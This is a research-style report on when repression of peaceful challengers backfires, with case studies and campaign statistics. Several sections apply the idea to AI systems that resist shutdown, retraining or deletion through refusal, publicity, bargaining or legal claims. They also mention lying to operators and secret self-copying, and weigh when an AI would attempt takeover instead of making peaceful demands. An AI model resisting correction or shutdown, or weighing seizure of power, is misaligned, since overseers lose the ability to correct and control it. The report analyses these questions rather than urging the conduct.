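# When repression of peaceful challengers backfires, and whether suppressing peaceful AI systems could do the same

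## What backfire is, and what it would mean for an AI

In the study of political conflict, repression backfires when it turns others against the authority that used it and leaves that authority worse off than if it had not repressed. Repression covers any action by an authority against people who challenge it, from bans and arrests to killing. Most research on backfire concerns governments that attack peaceful challengers, meaning people or movements that press demands against an authority's will without using or threatening physical harm. This report also asks whether people who shut down or retrained an AI system could provoke a similar reaction if the system had resisted human decisions only by peaceful means.

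### The Dili massacre

Indonesia invaded East Timor, a former Portuguese colony of some 700,000 people, in December 1975 and annexed it the following year. On 28 October 1991 security forces raided a church in the capital, Dili, where young independence activists had taken refuge, and the activist Sebastião Gomes died. On 12 November about 3,500 people attended a mass in his memory and then marched to his grave in the Santa Cruz cemetery, carrying independence banners. The resistance had picked a day when a United Nations torture investigator was in town. At the cemetery Indonesian soldiers fired automatic rifles into the crowd and kept killing people after the main burst of firing, according to *Unlawful Killings and Enforced Disappearances*, by Timor-Leste's truth commission, CAVR. The government admitted to 19 deaths. Asia Watch's *East Timor* (1991), a human rights report published a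 month later, put the toll at 75 to 200, and two Portuguese organisations later listed 271 dead.

The march, like most real movements, did not perfectly fit the definition of a peaceful challenger. In a scuffle on the way, demonstrators stabbed an Indonesian major and a private, and some marchers threw stones at a bank and a police building. Asia Watch pointed out that the stabbings took place almost an hour before the shooting and in a different part of the city. A UN investigator who visited in 1994 concluded that the march was a peaceful demonstration and that the marchers carried no firearms.

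The Dili massacre was not the first in East Timor. On 17 September 1983, soldiers killed a large group of villagers at Tahu Bein, near Kraras. CAVR collected the names of 141 victims, while individual reports put the number between 26 and 181. The death toll may therefore have been as high as in Dili, but other governments barely reacted. Asialink's *Timor Leste* notes that the Kraras killings went largely undocumented.

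*Repression, backfire, and the theory of transformative events* (Hess and Martin, 2006) gives two reasons for the earlier silence. Foreigners saw the conflict as a war in which both sides used violence, and Indonesia controlled nearly all communication with the outside world. By 1991 both conditions had changed. The resistance had moved its main effort from guerrilla fighting to urban protest, and in late 1988 Indonesia had begun to let foreign tourists in. Several Western journalists were at the cemetery, and the British film-maker Max Stahl recorded the shooting. Australian customs officers searched Stahl in Darwin, but he had given the tapes to someone who left by another route, and the film reached television stations around the world.

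Hess and Martin derive two conditions for backfire from such cases. An audience must see the repression as unjust, and the news must reach too many receptive people for the authority to ignore. The contrast between 1983 and 1991 fits this account but doesn't show how much each condition contributed, because peaceful protest and foreign cameras came to East Timor within a few years of each other. Hess and Martin chose their cases to generate hypotheses, and they call the absence of backfire "the usual scenario".

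### Who reacted, and how long it took

A bystander is someone who is neither the repressor nor the target but learns of the repression and may react. After the killings in Dili, the bystanders included television viewers abroad and people in Indonesia. Catholic bishops there disputed the official account, and student representatives from across Java condemned the killings and called for an arms embargo against their own country.

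Third-party support means that outsiders go beyond disapproval and help the challenger or penalise the repressor. In Indonesia's case, it came slowly. Asia Watch found that by mid-December 1991 most governments had expressed anger but taken no concrete measures. The Netherlands had postponed new development aid, but Britain had rejected an arms embargo. Japan, the largest donor, with $867 million in 1990, had only hinted that it might link its aid to the findings of an official inquiry. Canada and Denmark later suspended aid, and the US Congress cut off money for a military training programme. That programme was worth about $1.9 million, so the cut mattered more as a signal than as a financial loss.

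Defection is the withdrawal of obedience or support by people on whom the authority relies, such as soldiers, officials or staff. There was little of it at Dili. A police platoon at the cemetery seemed hesitant to advance, but army units overtook it and opened fire. The governor of East Timor, Mário Carrascalão, told a Jakarta newspaper that people had become more afraid of the authorities than of the guerrillas, and offered to resign if the inquiry did not satisfy him. This was open criticism from inside the administration, but not defection. A clear example came earlier, in August 1983, when 33 members of a village civil defence force in the east of the territory joined the guerrillas and took their weapons with them.

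Independence was still more than ten years away. President Suharto stayed in power until 1998, when an economic crisis and a mass uprising forced him out, and his successor allowed a vote on East Timor's future. On 30 August 1999, 78.5 per cent of voters rejected autonomy within Indonesia, on a turnout of about 98 per cent, according to *East Timor*, a background page on the later UN mission. Militias backed by the Indonesian military then attacked the population, and an international force intervened. The United Nations administered the territory until it became independent on 20 May 2002. Martin (2026), in *When repression backfires*, says only that the reaction to the massacre "arguably" played a key role in making this possible, and that caution is warranted because Suharto's fall had separate causes.

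### Three outcomes that share a name

Scholars apply the word backfire, or its near-synonym backlash, to at least three different outcomes.

Backfire can mean an increase in protest. In *Backlash*, a presentation that draws on a review of 91 articles, Ritter, Sun and Tyson (2025) use the term for cases in which repression drives more people to join in dissent or drives dissenters to do more. Researchers who adopt this meaning count marches, strikes or participants.

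Another is a loss of public support for the authority, which surveys can measure even where people are too afraid to protest. The evidence conflicts. Pop-Eleches and Way (2021) note in *Censorship and the Impact of Repression on Dissent* that attacks on an opposition often violate a community's norms and create outrage, but that violence may make a ruler more popular when people see the opposition as a threat.

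The most demanding meaning of backfire is the authority's eventual defeat, when the government falls, the occupier leaves or the law changes. Chenoweth and Stephan (2011), in *The Success of Nonviolent Resistance Campaigns*, count a campaign as a full success only if it achieved all its aims within a year of its peak and had a discernible effect on the result. They do not count the Greek resistance to the Nazi occupation as a full success, for instance, because the German withdrawal cannot be credited to the resistance alone.

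Whether an event backfired can depend on which of these measures is used, and when. The Dili massacre was followed by arrests and beatings in the city, and one local source told Asia Watch that the fear was worse than at any time since the invasion. That fear must have kept some people there at home. Yet 70 East Timorese students were arrested after a march in Jakarta a week later, and the resistance went on to intensify its protests and carry them into Indonesia proper. Support for Indonesia's position fell abroad, but how most Indonesians felt is much harder to establish. Indonesia's defeat, if it can be attributed to the massacre at all, took most of a decade.

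### Compared with what?

All three meanings compare what happened with what would have happened if the authority had held back, which nobody can observe. Suppose that 10,000 people march, the police shoot at them, and 20,000 march the following week. If the movement was growing so fast that 30,000 would have marched without the shooting, then the shooting kept 10,000 people away and did not backfire, even though the crowd doubled. Repression can also backfire when the crowd shrinks, for example if 8,000 people return but only 5,000 would have done so without the shooting because the first march had exhausted the movement.

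The effects of repression are even harder to isolate because governments do not repress at random. They tend to act when a challenge is already growing or when they are already in trouble. If a president's popularity drops after a crackdown, the cause may be the same economic slump that brought out the protesters. A government's defeat is the hardest outcome to attribute to repression, because so much else happens in the years between the crackdown and the defeat.

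Whether repression backfired also depends on what it is compared with. Indonesian commanders could have let the mourners lay their flowers and go home. They could have used tear gas, which Asia Watch considered an elementary precaution given how long the authorities had expected a demonstration. Or Indonesia could have used no repression in East Timor at all, in which case it would probably have lost the territory much earlier than 1999. The massacre may well have backfired compared with using tear gas, even though the wider policy of repression had kept Indonesia in control for sixteen years.

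Secrecy distorts the comparison further, because regimes hide much of their repression. Titova, Canen and colleagues (2025) show in *Revealed and Concealed Repression* that visible repression may even be negatively correlated with total repression. A historian who relied on foreign news reports would find Dili but miss Tahu Bein, and would conclude that massacres usually cause an outcry. Preventive repression leaves even fewer traces because it stops a challenge before it becomes visible. In October 1991, for example, the bishop of Dili reported that the authorities were threatening to kill anyone who demonstrated during a planned visit by Portuguese members of parliament.

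### The same terms applied to an AI

For an AI, the authority could be the company that trained the system, an organisation that runs it, or a government that regulates either of them. Suppressing an AI means shutting down, withdrawing, retraining or restricting it against its expressed preferences, so retiring a system that has expressed no objection does not count. Calling an action suppression does not imply that it is wrong, and there may be excellent reasons for it. The term also leaves open whether the system has feelings behind the preferences it expresses.

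The four measures differ in ways that could affect how people respond:

- **Shutdown** stops the system from running. Unlike the killing of a demonstrator it can be reversible, provided that the operator keeps a copy of the model.
- **Withdrawal from service** ends the public's access, although the developer may go on using the system internally. Users notice this at once, and some of them lose something they rely on.
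- **Retraining** alters the system itself, so that it behaves differently or no longer objects. Politics offers no close counterpart. A government can imprison a dissident but cannot dependably rewrite what the dissident wants.
- **Restricted access** leaves the system running but cuts it off from tools, from the internet, from stored memories or from particular users.

Before releasing a system, developers could also train it never to voice an objection. Outsiders would then see no challenge.

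A peaceful challenge by an AI could take several forms. The simplest is open refusal, in which the system declines a task and says so, much as striking workers do. It could appeal to its developer's staff or management to reconsider a decision. It could seek publicity by putting its case to users or journalists. It could bargain, for example by offering useful work or information about its own flaws in return for a promise not to delete it. And it could make legal claims, presumably with help from human lawyers.

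A system that lied to its operators or secretly copied itself to an outside computer would meet the definition of a peaceful challenger given above, because it would physically harm nobody, but many people would regard its conduct as an attack. The stabbings in Dili raised a similar difficulty, since Indonesian officials used them to describe the whole march as brutal. The forms of challenge listed here are all open, and they best support an analogy with peaceful protest.

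The remaining terms are easier to apply to AI. Bystanders would be users, journalists and the wider public. Some might react out of moral concern for AI, meaning they believe or feel that how an AI system is treated matters for the system's own sake. Others might just want their service back. Defection would mean that engineers refused to carry out a shutdown or resigned over it. Third-party support might come from a court, a legislature or a rival company willing to run the system. The three meanings of backfire also apply: more resistance from AI systems or their human supporters, less public trust in the developer, or a developer that has to reverse its decision. But the research on Dili and similar cases measured how people respond to the suffering of other people, so any conclusion about AI is an inference from it.

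Whether suppressing peaceful AI systems could backfire affects estimates of the risk that AI systems will seize power. A system that plans ahead would compare a violent attempt with its best peaceful alternative, weighing how likely each is to succeed and how bad failure would be. Many well-known arguments for expecting a takeover assume a system so capable that it could hardly fail, in which case even a slight gain would be reason enough to try. When success is uncertain, much depends on the system's goals. A system that seeks as much of the world's resources as possible has a great deal to gain from a takeover. One with a modest goal, such as continuing to run or finishing a project, would gain little more from ruling the world than from a concession. Such a system's choice could depend on how humans respond to peaceful demands. If they can suppress it without consequences for themselves,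 asking openly may achieve nothing except to reveal its aims. If suppression tends to turn users, staff or courts against those responsible, asking becomes a much better option.

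## The case that repressing peaceful challengers backfires

Scholars who regard backfire as a regular feature of politics argue that violence against people who visibly refuse to fight back harms an authority more than the same violence against armed rebels, because it drives away people whose cooperation the authority needs. They do not claim that every beating or massacre backfires. Their argument grew out of attempts to explain Mohandas Gandhi's campaigns against British rule in India, especially the salt campaign of 1930.

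### From moral to political jiu-jitsu

The colonial government had a monopoly on salt, taxed it, and let nobody make it without permission. Gandhi and his supporters walked about 200 miles to the sea to break this law in public. The march took 24 days, with stops for speeches. At the coast they gathered salty mud to make salt. The authorities arrested Gandhi and others, but his deputies kept the campaign going. At Dharasana, where police were guarding a salt works, marchers walked calmly forward and the police beat them to the ground with steel-clad batons. Helpers carried off the injured, more marchers stepped up, and nobody hit back. The police succeeded that day in keeping the marchers out, and so many were hurt that the organisers eventually called the action off.

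Richard Gregg, an American who went to India to study Gandhi's methods after seeing strikes fail in the 1920s, tried to explain how such a defeat could make a movement stronger. In *The Power of Nonviolence* (1934), he called the process "moral jiu-jitsu", after the martial art in which a fighter uses an opponent's own force to throw him. Gregg thought that a man who beats people who neither resist nor retaliate loses his moral balance and comes to feel distress and even revulsion at what he is doing.

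Thomas Weber, a scholar of Gandhi, searched the archives for evidence of how the police at Dharasana had responded to the marchers and concluded in 1993 that moral feelings had not held the police back. The marchers' passivity infuriated some officers, who hit harder. But the American correspondent Webb Miller saw the beatings, and more than a thousand newspapers printed his account. Hundreds of thousands of copies also circulated as leaflets. Brian Martin, in his foreword to Kurtz and Smithey's *The Paradox of Repression and Nonviolent Movements* (2018), credits Miller's account with causing widespread outrage and a surge of international support for Indian independence.

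The American scholar Gene Sharp reworked the idea to fit cases like this. In *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), he started from the theory that rulers depend on the consent of the people they rule, including the police, soldiers and officials who carry out their orders, and can't rule without it. On this theory, whether people go on obeying matters far more than whether a policeman feels ashamed. Sharp's "political jiu-jitsu" occurs when violence against peaceful people has any of three effects: more members of the grievance group (the people on whose behalf the movement acts) become active, uncommitted third parties begin to sympathise with that group, or some people on the attacker's own side have doubts, object or stop cooperating.

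One of Sharp's examples is Bloody Sunday, in January 1905, when the tsar's forces shot marchers who were bringing a petition to the Winter Palace in St Petersburg. Sharp wrote that the shootings destroyed the alliance between the poor and the tsar. Two days after the shootings, the finance minister, Vladimir Kokovtsev, reported to the tsar that they had damaged morale at home and Russia's credit abroad. The revolutionary upsurge that followed shook the regime, although Nicholas II kept his throne until 1917.

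Sharp argued that political jiu-jitsu requires protesters to stay nonviolent under attack, because their own violence makes the authority's violence look more justified, even if it is far greater. He also accepted that a campaign can win without jiu-jitsu, for instance because the rulers give in, and that rulers may find ways to frustrate a movement without public brutality. But he examined only cases in which jiu-jitsu had occurred, so his book could not show how often attacks on peaceful protesters produce it.

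Martin took up the cases Sharp had left out. He argued that authorities try to prevent outrage by hiding what happened, disparaging the victims, reinterpreting the event, referring complaints to official bodies that give an appearance of justice, and intimidating or rewarding the people involved. The British used all five methods in 1930. For example, they tried to stop Miller's dispatches from leaving India and said the marchers were faking their injuries. Proponents of the backfire view can therefore explain a massacre without consequences by saying that people would have been outraged if the perpetrators hadn't kept them from learning of it or seeing it as unjust. This explanation is plausible for East Timor before 1991. But it also makes the theory harder to refute, since a lack of outrage can always be attributed to successful concealment, and the best evidence of the five methods comes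 from cases in which they failed.

### How the mechanism is supposed to work

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth 2008), an article comparing nonviolent campaigns with armed ones, gives the fullest modern statement of this view. It describes a sequence that begins with an act of violence and may end with a government making concessions.

The first two steps match Hess and Martin's conditions: the violence has to look unjust, and the news has to spread. Violence against peaceful challengers is more likely to look unjust, because people infer what a group wants from what it does. They tend to think that a group that plants bombs has extreme aims and cannot be bargained with, whatever aims it states, and that a group that marches and strikes is more open to a deal. A government can therefore present an attack on bombers as self-defence, but it has much more trouble justifying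 an attack on people who have publicly committed to nonviolence and don't retaliate.

Stephan and Chenoweth argue that it matters whether people hear about the protesters' restraint as well as the violence against them. Some people in the country who hear about both then join the movement. *The Success of Nonviolent Resistance Campaigns*, the opening chapter of their later book, argues that this is easier than joining an armed group because the moral, physical, informational and commitment barriers are lower. Someone who would never shoot a policeman, or who is too old to live in the mountains, can still stay away from work. Wider participation makes the campaign harder to crush and means the regime loses more by keeping things as they are.

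Pressure then builds inside the regime. Soldiers and police are more likely to think about the political and personal consequences of firing when they face an unarmed crowd than when they face armed insurgents. Changing sides is also less dangerous, because insurgents may kill or torture soldiers who surrender, while a movement that has renounced violence offers them some assurance of safety. If enough soldiers and police refuse to act, the government can no longer enforce its orders.

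The Philippines in 1986 is an often-cited example. President Ferdinand Marcos declared himself the winner of an election although election monitors reported otherwise, and his opponent, Cory Aquino, led a rally of two million people. A strike, boycotts and a run on state-controlled banks followed. When a dissident faction of the army sided with the opposition, unarmed civilians, including nuns and priests, surrounded its barracks and stood between the rebel soldiers and those still loyal to Marcos. The US government signalled its support for the opposition, and American helicopters took Marcos out of the country. The episode is good evidence that defection can decide a conflict, but weaker evidence that repression causes defection, because a disputed election had set off the crisis.

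The last part of the mechanism is the reaction of other governments, which are more likely to condemn and sanction a state for attacking peaceful protesters than for fighting insurgents. Some may even help a state fight insurgents. Stephan and Chenoweth expect the combined pressure at home and abroad to lead governments to accommodate nonviolent campaigns more often than violent ones.

They add that repressing violent groups can also backfire, though they argue that this is rarer. Harsh treatment by British forces in Northern Ireland, for example, increased support for the Provisional IRA. They also say that a movement may have less leverage over opponents who differ from it in religion, language or culture. This could matter a great deal, since many of the worst massacres, including the one in Dili, have taken place across such divides.

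### What the campaign data show

To test the argument, Stephan and Chenoweth assembled the Nonviolent and Violent Campaigns and Outcomes (NAVCO) data set, which covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Most aimed to bring down a regime, end an occupation or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* (Crabtree and Holbein, 2026) disputes this overall advantage.

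The result most relevant to repression comes from 234 campaigns that governments met with violence. Among these, the odds of full success rather than failure were 6.4 times as high for nonviolent campaigns as for violent ones, and the odds of partial success rather than failure were almost twelve times as high. The article describes the first result as making success six times likelier, but a ratio of odds exaggerates the difference in likelihood. For example, if one in five violent campaigns succeeded and the rest failed, odds 6.4 times as high would mean that about three in five nonviolent campaigns succeeded. That is about three times the success rate, which is still a large difference.

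This comparison supports the claim that peaceful movements withstand violence better than armed ones, but it cannot show that violence backfired, because governments used violence against every campaign it covers.

Stephan and Chenoweth had predicted that a regime's use of violence would raise nonviolent campaigns' chances of success and lower those of violent campaigns. They tested this by analysing the two types separately. The table shows how much each factor multiplied the odds of full success rather than failure.

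| Factor | 94 nonviolent campaigns | 173 violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| The government used violence against the campaign | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Large-scale defection in the security forces | 46.5 | No significant effect |
| International sanctions over the treatment of the campaign | No significant effect | 2.6 (weak evidence) |
| Open material support from a foreign state | No significant effect | 2.8 (weak evidence) |

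Contrary to the prediction, regime violence did not help nonviolent campaigns succeed. The estimate leaned towards lower odds of success, but it was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. This is the article's closest test of backfire in the sense of a government's eventual defeat.

It is unclear how much weight this failure deserves. The separate analyses cover 267 campaigns, and 234 campaigns met violence, so only about 33 across both types can have escaped it, which is a small group for comparison. The measure of violence was also a simple yes or no, which puts a government that ordered some beatings in the same category as one that ordered a massacre. But the data also contain a bias that should have favoured the prediction. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that the data omit movements that governments crushed in their infancy, and they call this the major limitation of the study.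 Including those movements would have made repression look more effective.

The evidence on defection is similarly mixed. Nonviolent campaigns that provoked large-scale defections from the security forces were far more likely to succeed than those that did not. The ratio of 46.5 probably means that very few nonviolent campaigns failed after such defections, so the exact number is not very reliable. Soldiers may bring down a government by deserting it, but they may also desert because they see it is about to fall. The data describe each campaign as a whole, so they do not distinguish between these explanations.

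A bigger problem for the theory is that nonviolent methods had no significant effect on whether the security forces defected. Defections occurred in 52 per cent of successful nonviolent campaigns and 32 per cent of successful violent ones, but that comparison leaves out all the campaigns that failed. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that their measure was too strict, because it counted only large-scale, systematic failures by the security forces to carry out orders and ignored civil servants, whose loyalty may shift even when soldiers stay loyal. Stephan and Chenoweth think this happened in many of the 1989 revolutions in Europe.

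Contrary to the expected pattern, sanctions and open support from foreign states seem to have helped violent campaigns but had no detectable effect on nonviolent ones. The article offers several explanations. Sanctions may impoverish the ordinary people on whom a mass movement relies, whereas armed groups can take what they need by force. Foreign backing can make a movement look less like a local cause, or tempt activists to rely on outsiders instead of recruiting neighbours. The study's measures may also have missed the kinds of outside help that matter most to peaceful movements, such as press coverage, diplomatic pressure and the work of private organisations. As of 2008, case studies such as East Timor supported the foreign part of the mechanism, but it had little statistical support.

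All these numbers are from the article as published in 2008. In April 2026, Chenoweth and Stephan issued an erratum and 13 pages of corrected tables for their later book, *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), which uses the same 323 campaigns. The 2008 figures are therefore best treated as the original results, not as current estimates.

### How soldiers disobey

In *Disaggregating Defection*, Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025) offer an explanation for the puzzling result on defection. They argue that earlier studies reached mixed conclusions partly because they grouped together very different kinds of disloyalty. A conscript who aims over the heads of a crowd and a colonel who takes his regiment over to the rebels are both disloyal, but they take different risks and affect the balance of power differently.

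Dahl and colleagues separated these behaviours and found that large-scale shifts in loyalty took different forms in nonviolent and violent campaigns. Security forces facing a nonviolent campaign were more likely to shirk their duties, to criticise the regime or voice support for the opposition, and to withdraw their support from the regime. Desertion and side-switching were more common in violent campaigns.

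The explanation lies in what soldiers and police risk in each type of conflict. In a civil war, a soldier who stays risks being killed, which gives him a strong reason to desert, and rebels with their own territory and army give him somewhere to go. The East Timorese civil defence members who joined the guerrillas in 1983 fit this pattern. A policeman facing a crowd of strikers is in much less danger and has no rebel army to join. He may dread having to hurt them, but he can avoid that without deserting, by arriving late or failing to find the people he is supposed to arrest.

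This matters for the theory because it changes what peaceful challengers can hope to gain from a crackdown. Their best hope is that the government will be unable to use its weapons, and they should not expect to acquire those weapons themselves. By Sharp's account of power, that could be enough, since an order to fire has no effect if nobody carries it out. The difference between forms of defection may also explain why the 2008 analysis found so little. Counting all major defections together combines behaviour that is more common in nonviolent campaigns with behaviour that is more common in violent ones, so the differences may partly cancel out.

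But shirking helps a movement less reliably than side-switching does. A soldier who has joined the rebels can seldom go back, while one who has been shirking can start obeying again as soon as the government looks secure. Commanders can also send in other units when some are reluctant, as happened in Dili. And the finding concerns the methods a campaign used, not the effect of repressing it. Security forces may be slow to act against a peaceful movement because they share its grievances, whether or not anyone has been shot. *Security force disloyalty in nonviolent and violent campaigns, 1970–2013* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and colleagues, 2026) provides a data set that other researchers can use to examine such questions.

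### When killings lead to more protest

A study that starts from acts of repression addresses backfire more directly than one that starts from campaigns. *Explaining political jiu-jitsu*, by Sutton, Butcher and Svensson (2014), covers cases from 1989 to 2011 in which governments used extreme violence against unarmed protests. The researchers combined records of these cases from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish research project, with the NAVCO data. They asked what distinguished the killings that hurt the government from those that did not, and theirs was the first statistical study to examine reactions at home and abroad separately.

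When a campaign had organisational infrastructure before the killings, domestic protest was more likely to grow afterwards and members of the security forces were more likely to defect. This makes sense if outrage is common but hard to act on. Someone appalled by a shooting still needs to know where the next march will be and whether others will turn up, and can find out through an existing network. International reaction was not linked to infrastructure in this way. Foreign governments and publics can ignore the killing of people in a well-organised movement, yet respond to killings in a country where the opposition is barely organised.

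Ongoing campaigns with their own media, whether traditional or online, were more likely to gain supporters at home after repression and more likely to see international repercussions. A movement with its own newspaper, radio station or website depends less on foreign journalists than the resistance in Dili did.

Sutton and colleagues conclude that organisation, and communication in particular, makes killing unarmed civilians backfire on a government. This result is encouraging for people who hold that backfire is a regular process, because a movement can build organisation and communication channels in advance. It also narrows their claim, because peaceful conduct alone does not produce the effect. People who protest spontaneously, without an organisation or a press of their own, may get little benefit from having behaved well. Well-organised movements probably differ from others in other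 ways too, such as how popular they were to begin with, so some of the difference that Sutton and colleagues attribute to organisation may have other causes.

The study also identified a selection effect in the NAVCO data. NAVCO records campaigns, and a protest that collapses after a single massacre may never become one. A researcher who looks only at campaigns will therefore find that repression is often followed by further protest, partly because protests that continue are more likely to enter the data. Lists of killings reduce this problem because they can include a massacre even if nobody protested again.

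### Rulers who expect backfire

Visible cases of backfire may show only part of its influence. A ruler who expects shooting at a peaceful crowd to end badly may decide not to shoot. The prospect of backfire has then protected the protesters, even though there is no massacre to count.

Backfire could restrain a cautious government even if it were quite rare. Suppose a ruler would gain one unit of advantage by shooting protesters to clear a square, but would lose twenty if the killings turned the army or foreign lenders against him. On average, shooting would lose him more than it gained whenever the chance of backfire exceeded one in 21, or slightly less than 5 per cent.

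Deterrence would also distort the statistics. If shooting would backfire at 30 of 100 peaceful protests, and rulers recognise 25 of those 30 and don't shoot, they shoot at the other 75 and it backfires at five. An observer who studies the shootings would estimate a backfire rate of about 7 per cent, although it would have been 30 per cent if rulers had shot at random. This bias is the opposite of the one caused by movements that disappear early, and nobody knows which is larger.

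It is hard to show that fear of backfire explains a government's restraint. Most protests pass without violence because they threaten nobody important or because the law protects them. In a May 2018 post listed in *Posts by Erica Chenoweth*, Chenoweth and the political scientist Evan Perkoski reported that states are far less likely to use mass violence against nonviolent uprisings than against violent ones. We would expect this if fear of backfire deterred governments. But armed rebels give a government military reasons to kill that strikers do not, so the difference would probably exist even if no ruler worried about outrage.

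The thesis *Anticipating backfire* predicts more specifically that leaders should be less willing to repress peaceful dissent in countries with both a free press and a constitutional right of petition. Nonviolent dissidents tend to resemble the general public more than armed ones do, which raises the chance that the public will object to an attack on them. Leaders know this but cannot easily tell how many people will find out or how angry they will be. The two institutions help them judge, because a free press makes it likely that the news will spread and a right of petition suggests that angry citizens will mobilise. But countries with a free press usually also have independent courts and competitive elections, which restrain leaders for other reasons, so a lower rate of repression there would support the theory but not prove it.

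In the foreword to Kurtz and Smithey's volume, Martin notes that there is little public information on whether authorities consider the possibility of backfire. He suspects they often sense it intuitively, since they go to such lengths to hide what they do. He also warns against assuming that they are calculating coldly, because people who order or commit atrocities commonly believe that they are in the right or are the real victims. A ruler who believes this may not expect outrage. Martin nevertheless thinks protesters can deter attacks by openly preparing to record and broadcast them.

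The salt campaign suggests what deterrence can achieve. Gandhi did nothing illegal on his way to the sea. Arresting him early would have looked like a provocation and might have stirred up more resistance, but each day the British waited brought him more support. They let him reach the coast, but the same risk did not stop them from arresting him there or beating his followers at Dharasana.

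## The case that repression usually succeeds

People remember the salt campaign and the Dili massacre because the violence had consequences that the authorities did not expect. A successful crackdown tends to end the protest and leave foreigners little to write about. Brian Martin, who has spent years documenting backfire, wrote in 2026 that most violence against peaceful protesters, or against civilians who don't resist, does not backfire on the attackers. One of his examples is the mass killing in Indonesia in 1965 and 1966, which met little resistance and caused little outrage.

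Repression can work by jailing the organisers who know how to call the next march. Shooting or arresting marchers also makes joining more dangerous for everyone else, including people disgusted by the violence. Someone can hate the government more than before and still stay at home, so public anger alone does not show that a crackdown has failed. Publicity doesn't guarantee backfire either. Television audiences around the world followed the Chinese army's assault on demonstrators in Beijing in June 1989, and Western governments imposed sanctions, but the Communist Party still governs China.

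### Sharpeville and the years after it

On 21 March 1960, several thousand people gathered outside the police station in Sharpeville, a black township south of Johannesburg. The Pan Africanist Congress, a movement opposed to white rule, had asked black South Africans to leave their legally required passes at home and offer themselves for arrest. Some people threw stones. The police fired into the crowd and killed at least 69 people, shooting many of them in the back.

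For a few weeks the police shootings at Sharpeville seemed to have backfired. Strikes and marches spread, the United Nations Security Council deplored the government's actions, foreign investors pulled their money out, and the government briefly stopped enforcing the pass laws. Then it declared a state of emergency, detained more than 10,000 people, and banned both the Pan Africanist Congress and the older African National Congress. The two movements went underground and formed armed wings. By the mid-1960s the police had imprisoned most of their leaders or driven them abroad, foreign investors had returned, and the economy was growing fast. Black South Africans did not protest on a comparable scale again until the 1970s.

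An observer in 1965 would have called the Sharpeville crackdown a success. The government gained more than ten years of quiet, which was much of what it wanted, although Sharpeville helped to make South Africa an outcast long before white rule ended in 1994. The shooting and the bans also pushed two movements that had relied on peaceful protest towards sabotage and guerrilla war, which made it easier for the government to present them as terrorists.

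### How authorities contain outrage

Martin attributes such outcomes to the five methods of containing outrage, which failed the British in 1930 but often succeed. He gives a counter to each. Sharpeville, one of the cases he has studied, illustrates the methods.

| Method | Sharpeville | Counter |
|---|---|---|
| Cover-up | Largely impossible, because a reporter and a photographer from the magazine *Drum* saw the shooting | Exposure: record the event and get the evidence out |
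| Devaluation of the target | A senior police officer told the inquiry that Africans could not gather without violence | Validation: show the victims as people whose lives matter |
| Reinterpretation | Officials said that an armed crowd had attacked the police | Interpretation: explain why the event was unjust and expose the lies |
| Official channels | A judge held an inquiry that did not fix blame, and parliament later barred victims from suing | Mobilisation: keep campaigning instead of waiting for a verdict |
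| Intimidation | The government detained thousands and banned the main movements | Resistance: refuse to be silenced, if necessary by speaking from somewhere safe |

Cover-up alone is often enough to prevent backfire. When Argentina's military government made its opponents disappear (between 1974 and 1983, by Martin's dating), many people guessed what was happening, but the lack of evidence made it harder to organise opposition. The other four methods become important once the news is out.

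People can disagree about what an event means even when it was filmed. After four Los Angeles police officers beat a motorist, Rodney King, in 1991, their lawyers showed the jury a bystander's video of the beating and argued that police procedure justified each blow. The jury convicted none of them. Days of rioting followed, so the lawyers' account was evidently less convincing to the city's residents than to the jury.

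Martin considers official channels the hardest method to counter, because many people believe, sometimes correctly, that courts and inquiries are the right place to deal with abuse. But an inquiry into a powerful institution can take so long that public concern fades, and any punishment tends to fall on junior people. Campaigners who stop protesting while they wait for the findings lose momentum, and the government may then ignore the recommendations.

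Who confronts the authorities also matters. Nuns stood at the front of some crowds that faced Ferdinand Marcos's troops in Manila, and mothers of the disappeared led a powerful protest in Argentina. Both groups were hard to portray as dangerous. Martin concedes that this tactic relies on stereotypes, such as the idea that women are more moral than men. It also offers little to people the public already fears.

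Rulers don't always hide their violence. Chenoweth (2025), in *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements*, describes how Myanmar's military regime cut off the internet to stop its opponents from organising. After doing something horrific to an activist, it restored the connection long enough for the news to spread, then cut it again. People learned enough to be terrified but could not plan a response. Martin takes rulers' secrecy as a sign that they fear outrage and recommends exposure as the remedy for cover-up, but in this case exposure served the regime.

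### Stopping protest before it starts

All five methods deal with events that have already happened. Preventive repression leaves the authorities with much less to explain. In March 2011, Zimbabwe's opposition appeared to be planning a march. The authorities deployed riot police and arrested organisers, and no march took place. In August 2018, after a disputed election, Zimbabwean soldiers fired on crowds and beat protesters, and the international press published photographs and video. The government survived both episodes, but the United States expressed concern about the first and imposed sanctions over the second.

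Andirin, Neggers and colleagues (2025), in *Surveillance of Repression*, use this pair of cases to introduce a study of how governments choose between preventing protests and reactive repression, meaning beating or arresting people who are already protesting. In their model, grievances arise at random, and an opposition group decides whether to plan a protest publicly, plan it secretly or do nothing. Secret planning is harder for the group, but the government is less likely to thwart it. The government looks for signs of a coming protest and can block it, for example by closing public spaces or shutting down communications. Blocking disrupts the economy, so the government does it only when it thinks a protest is likely enough.

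Suppose that a government loses one unit by closing the city centre, which always prevents a protest, and ten units if a protest takes place. Closing the centre is worthwhile for the government whenever the chance of a protest is above 10 per cent. Now suppose that foreign governments start to punish the shooting of protesters, which raises the government's loss from a protest to 20 units. The threshold falls to 5 per cent, and the government starts to block protests that it would previously have risked. Sanctions against visible brutality can therefore increase less visible repression.

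The model also suggests a way to measure prevention, which is otherwise difficult because prevented protests never happen. In a highly preventive country, the government can foresee any protest that outsiders can, and it will block it, so the protests that do occur surprise everyone. If people regularly announce protests and then hold them, the government must be tolerating some protests it could have stopped.

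To apply this idea, Andirin and colleagues used security alerts from 2010 to 2019 issued by Crisis24, a company that warns business clients about disruption. On their main index, a country scores zero in a month when the alerts flagged a protest in advance and one in a month when they did not. The alerts miss many small protests that country experts record, but they cover about as many protests as other global sources, or more. They also covered over 89 per cent of severe natural disasters, compared with 38 per cent for the closest public database, which suggests that the company's analysts rarely overlook major events.

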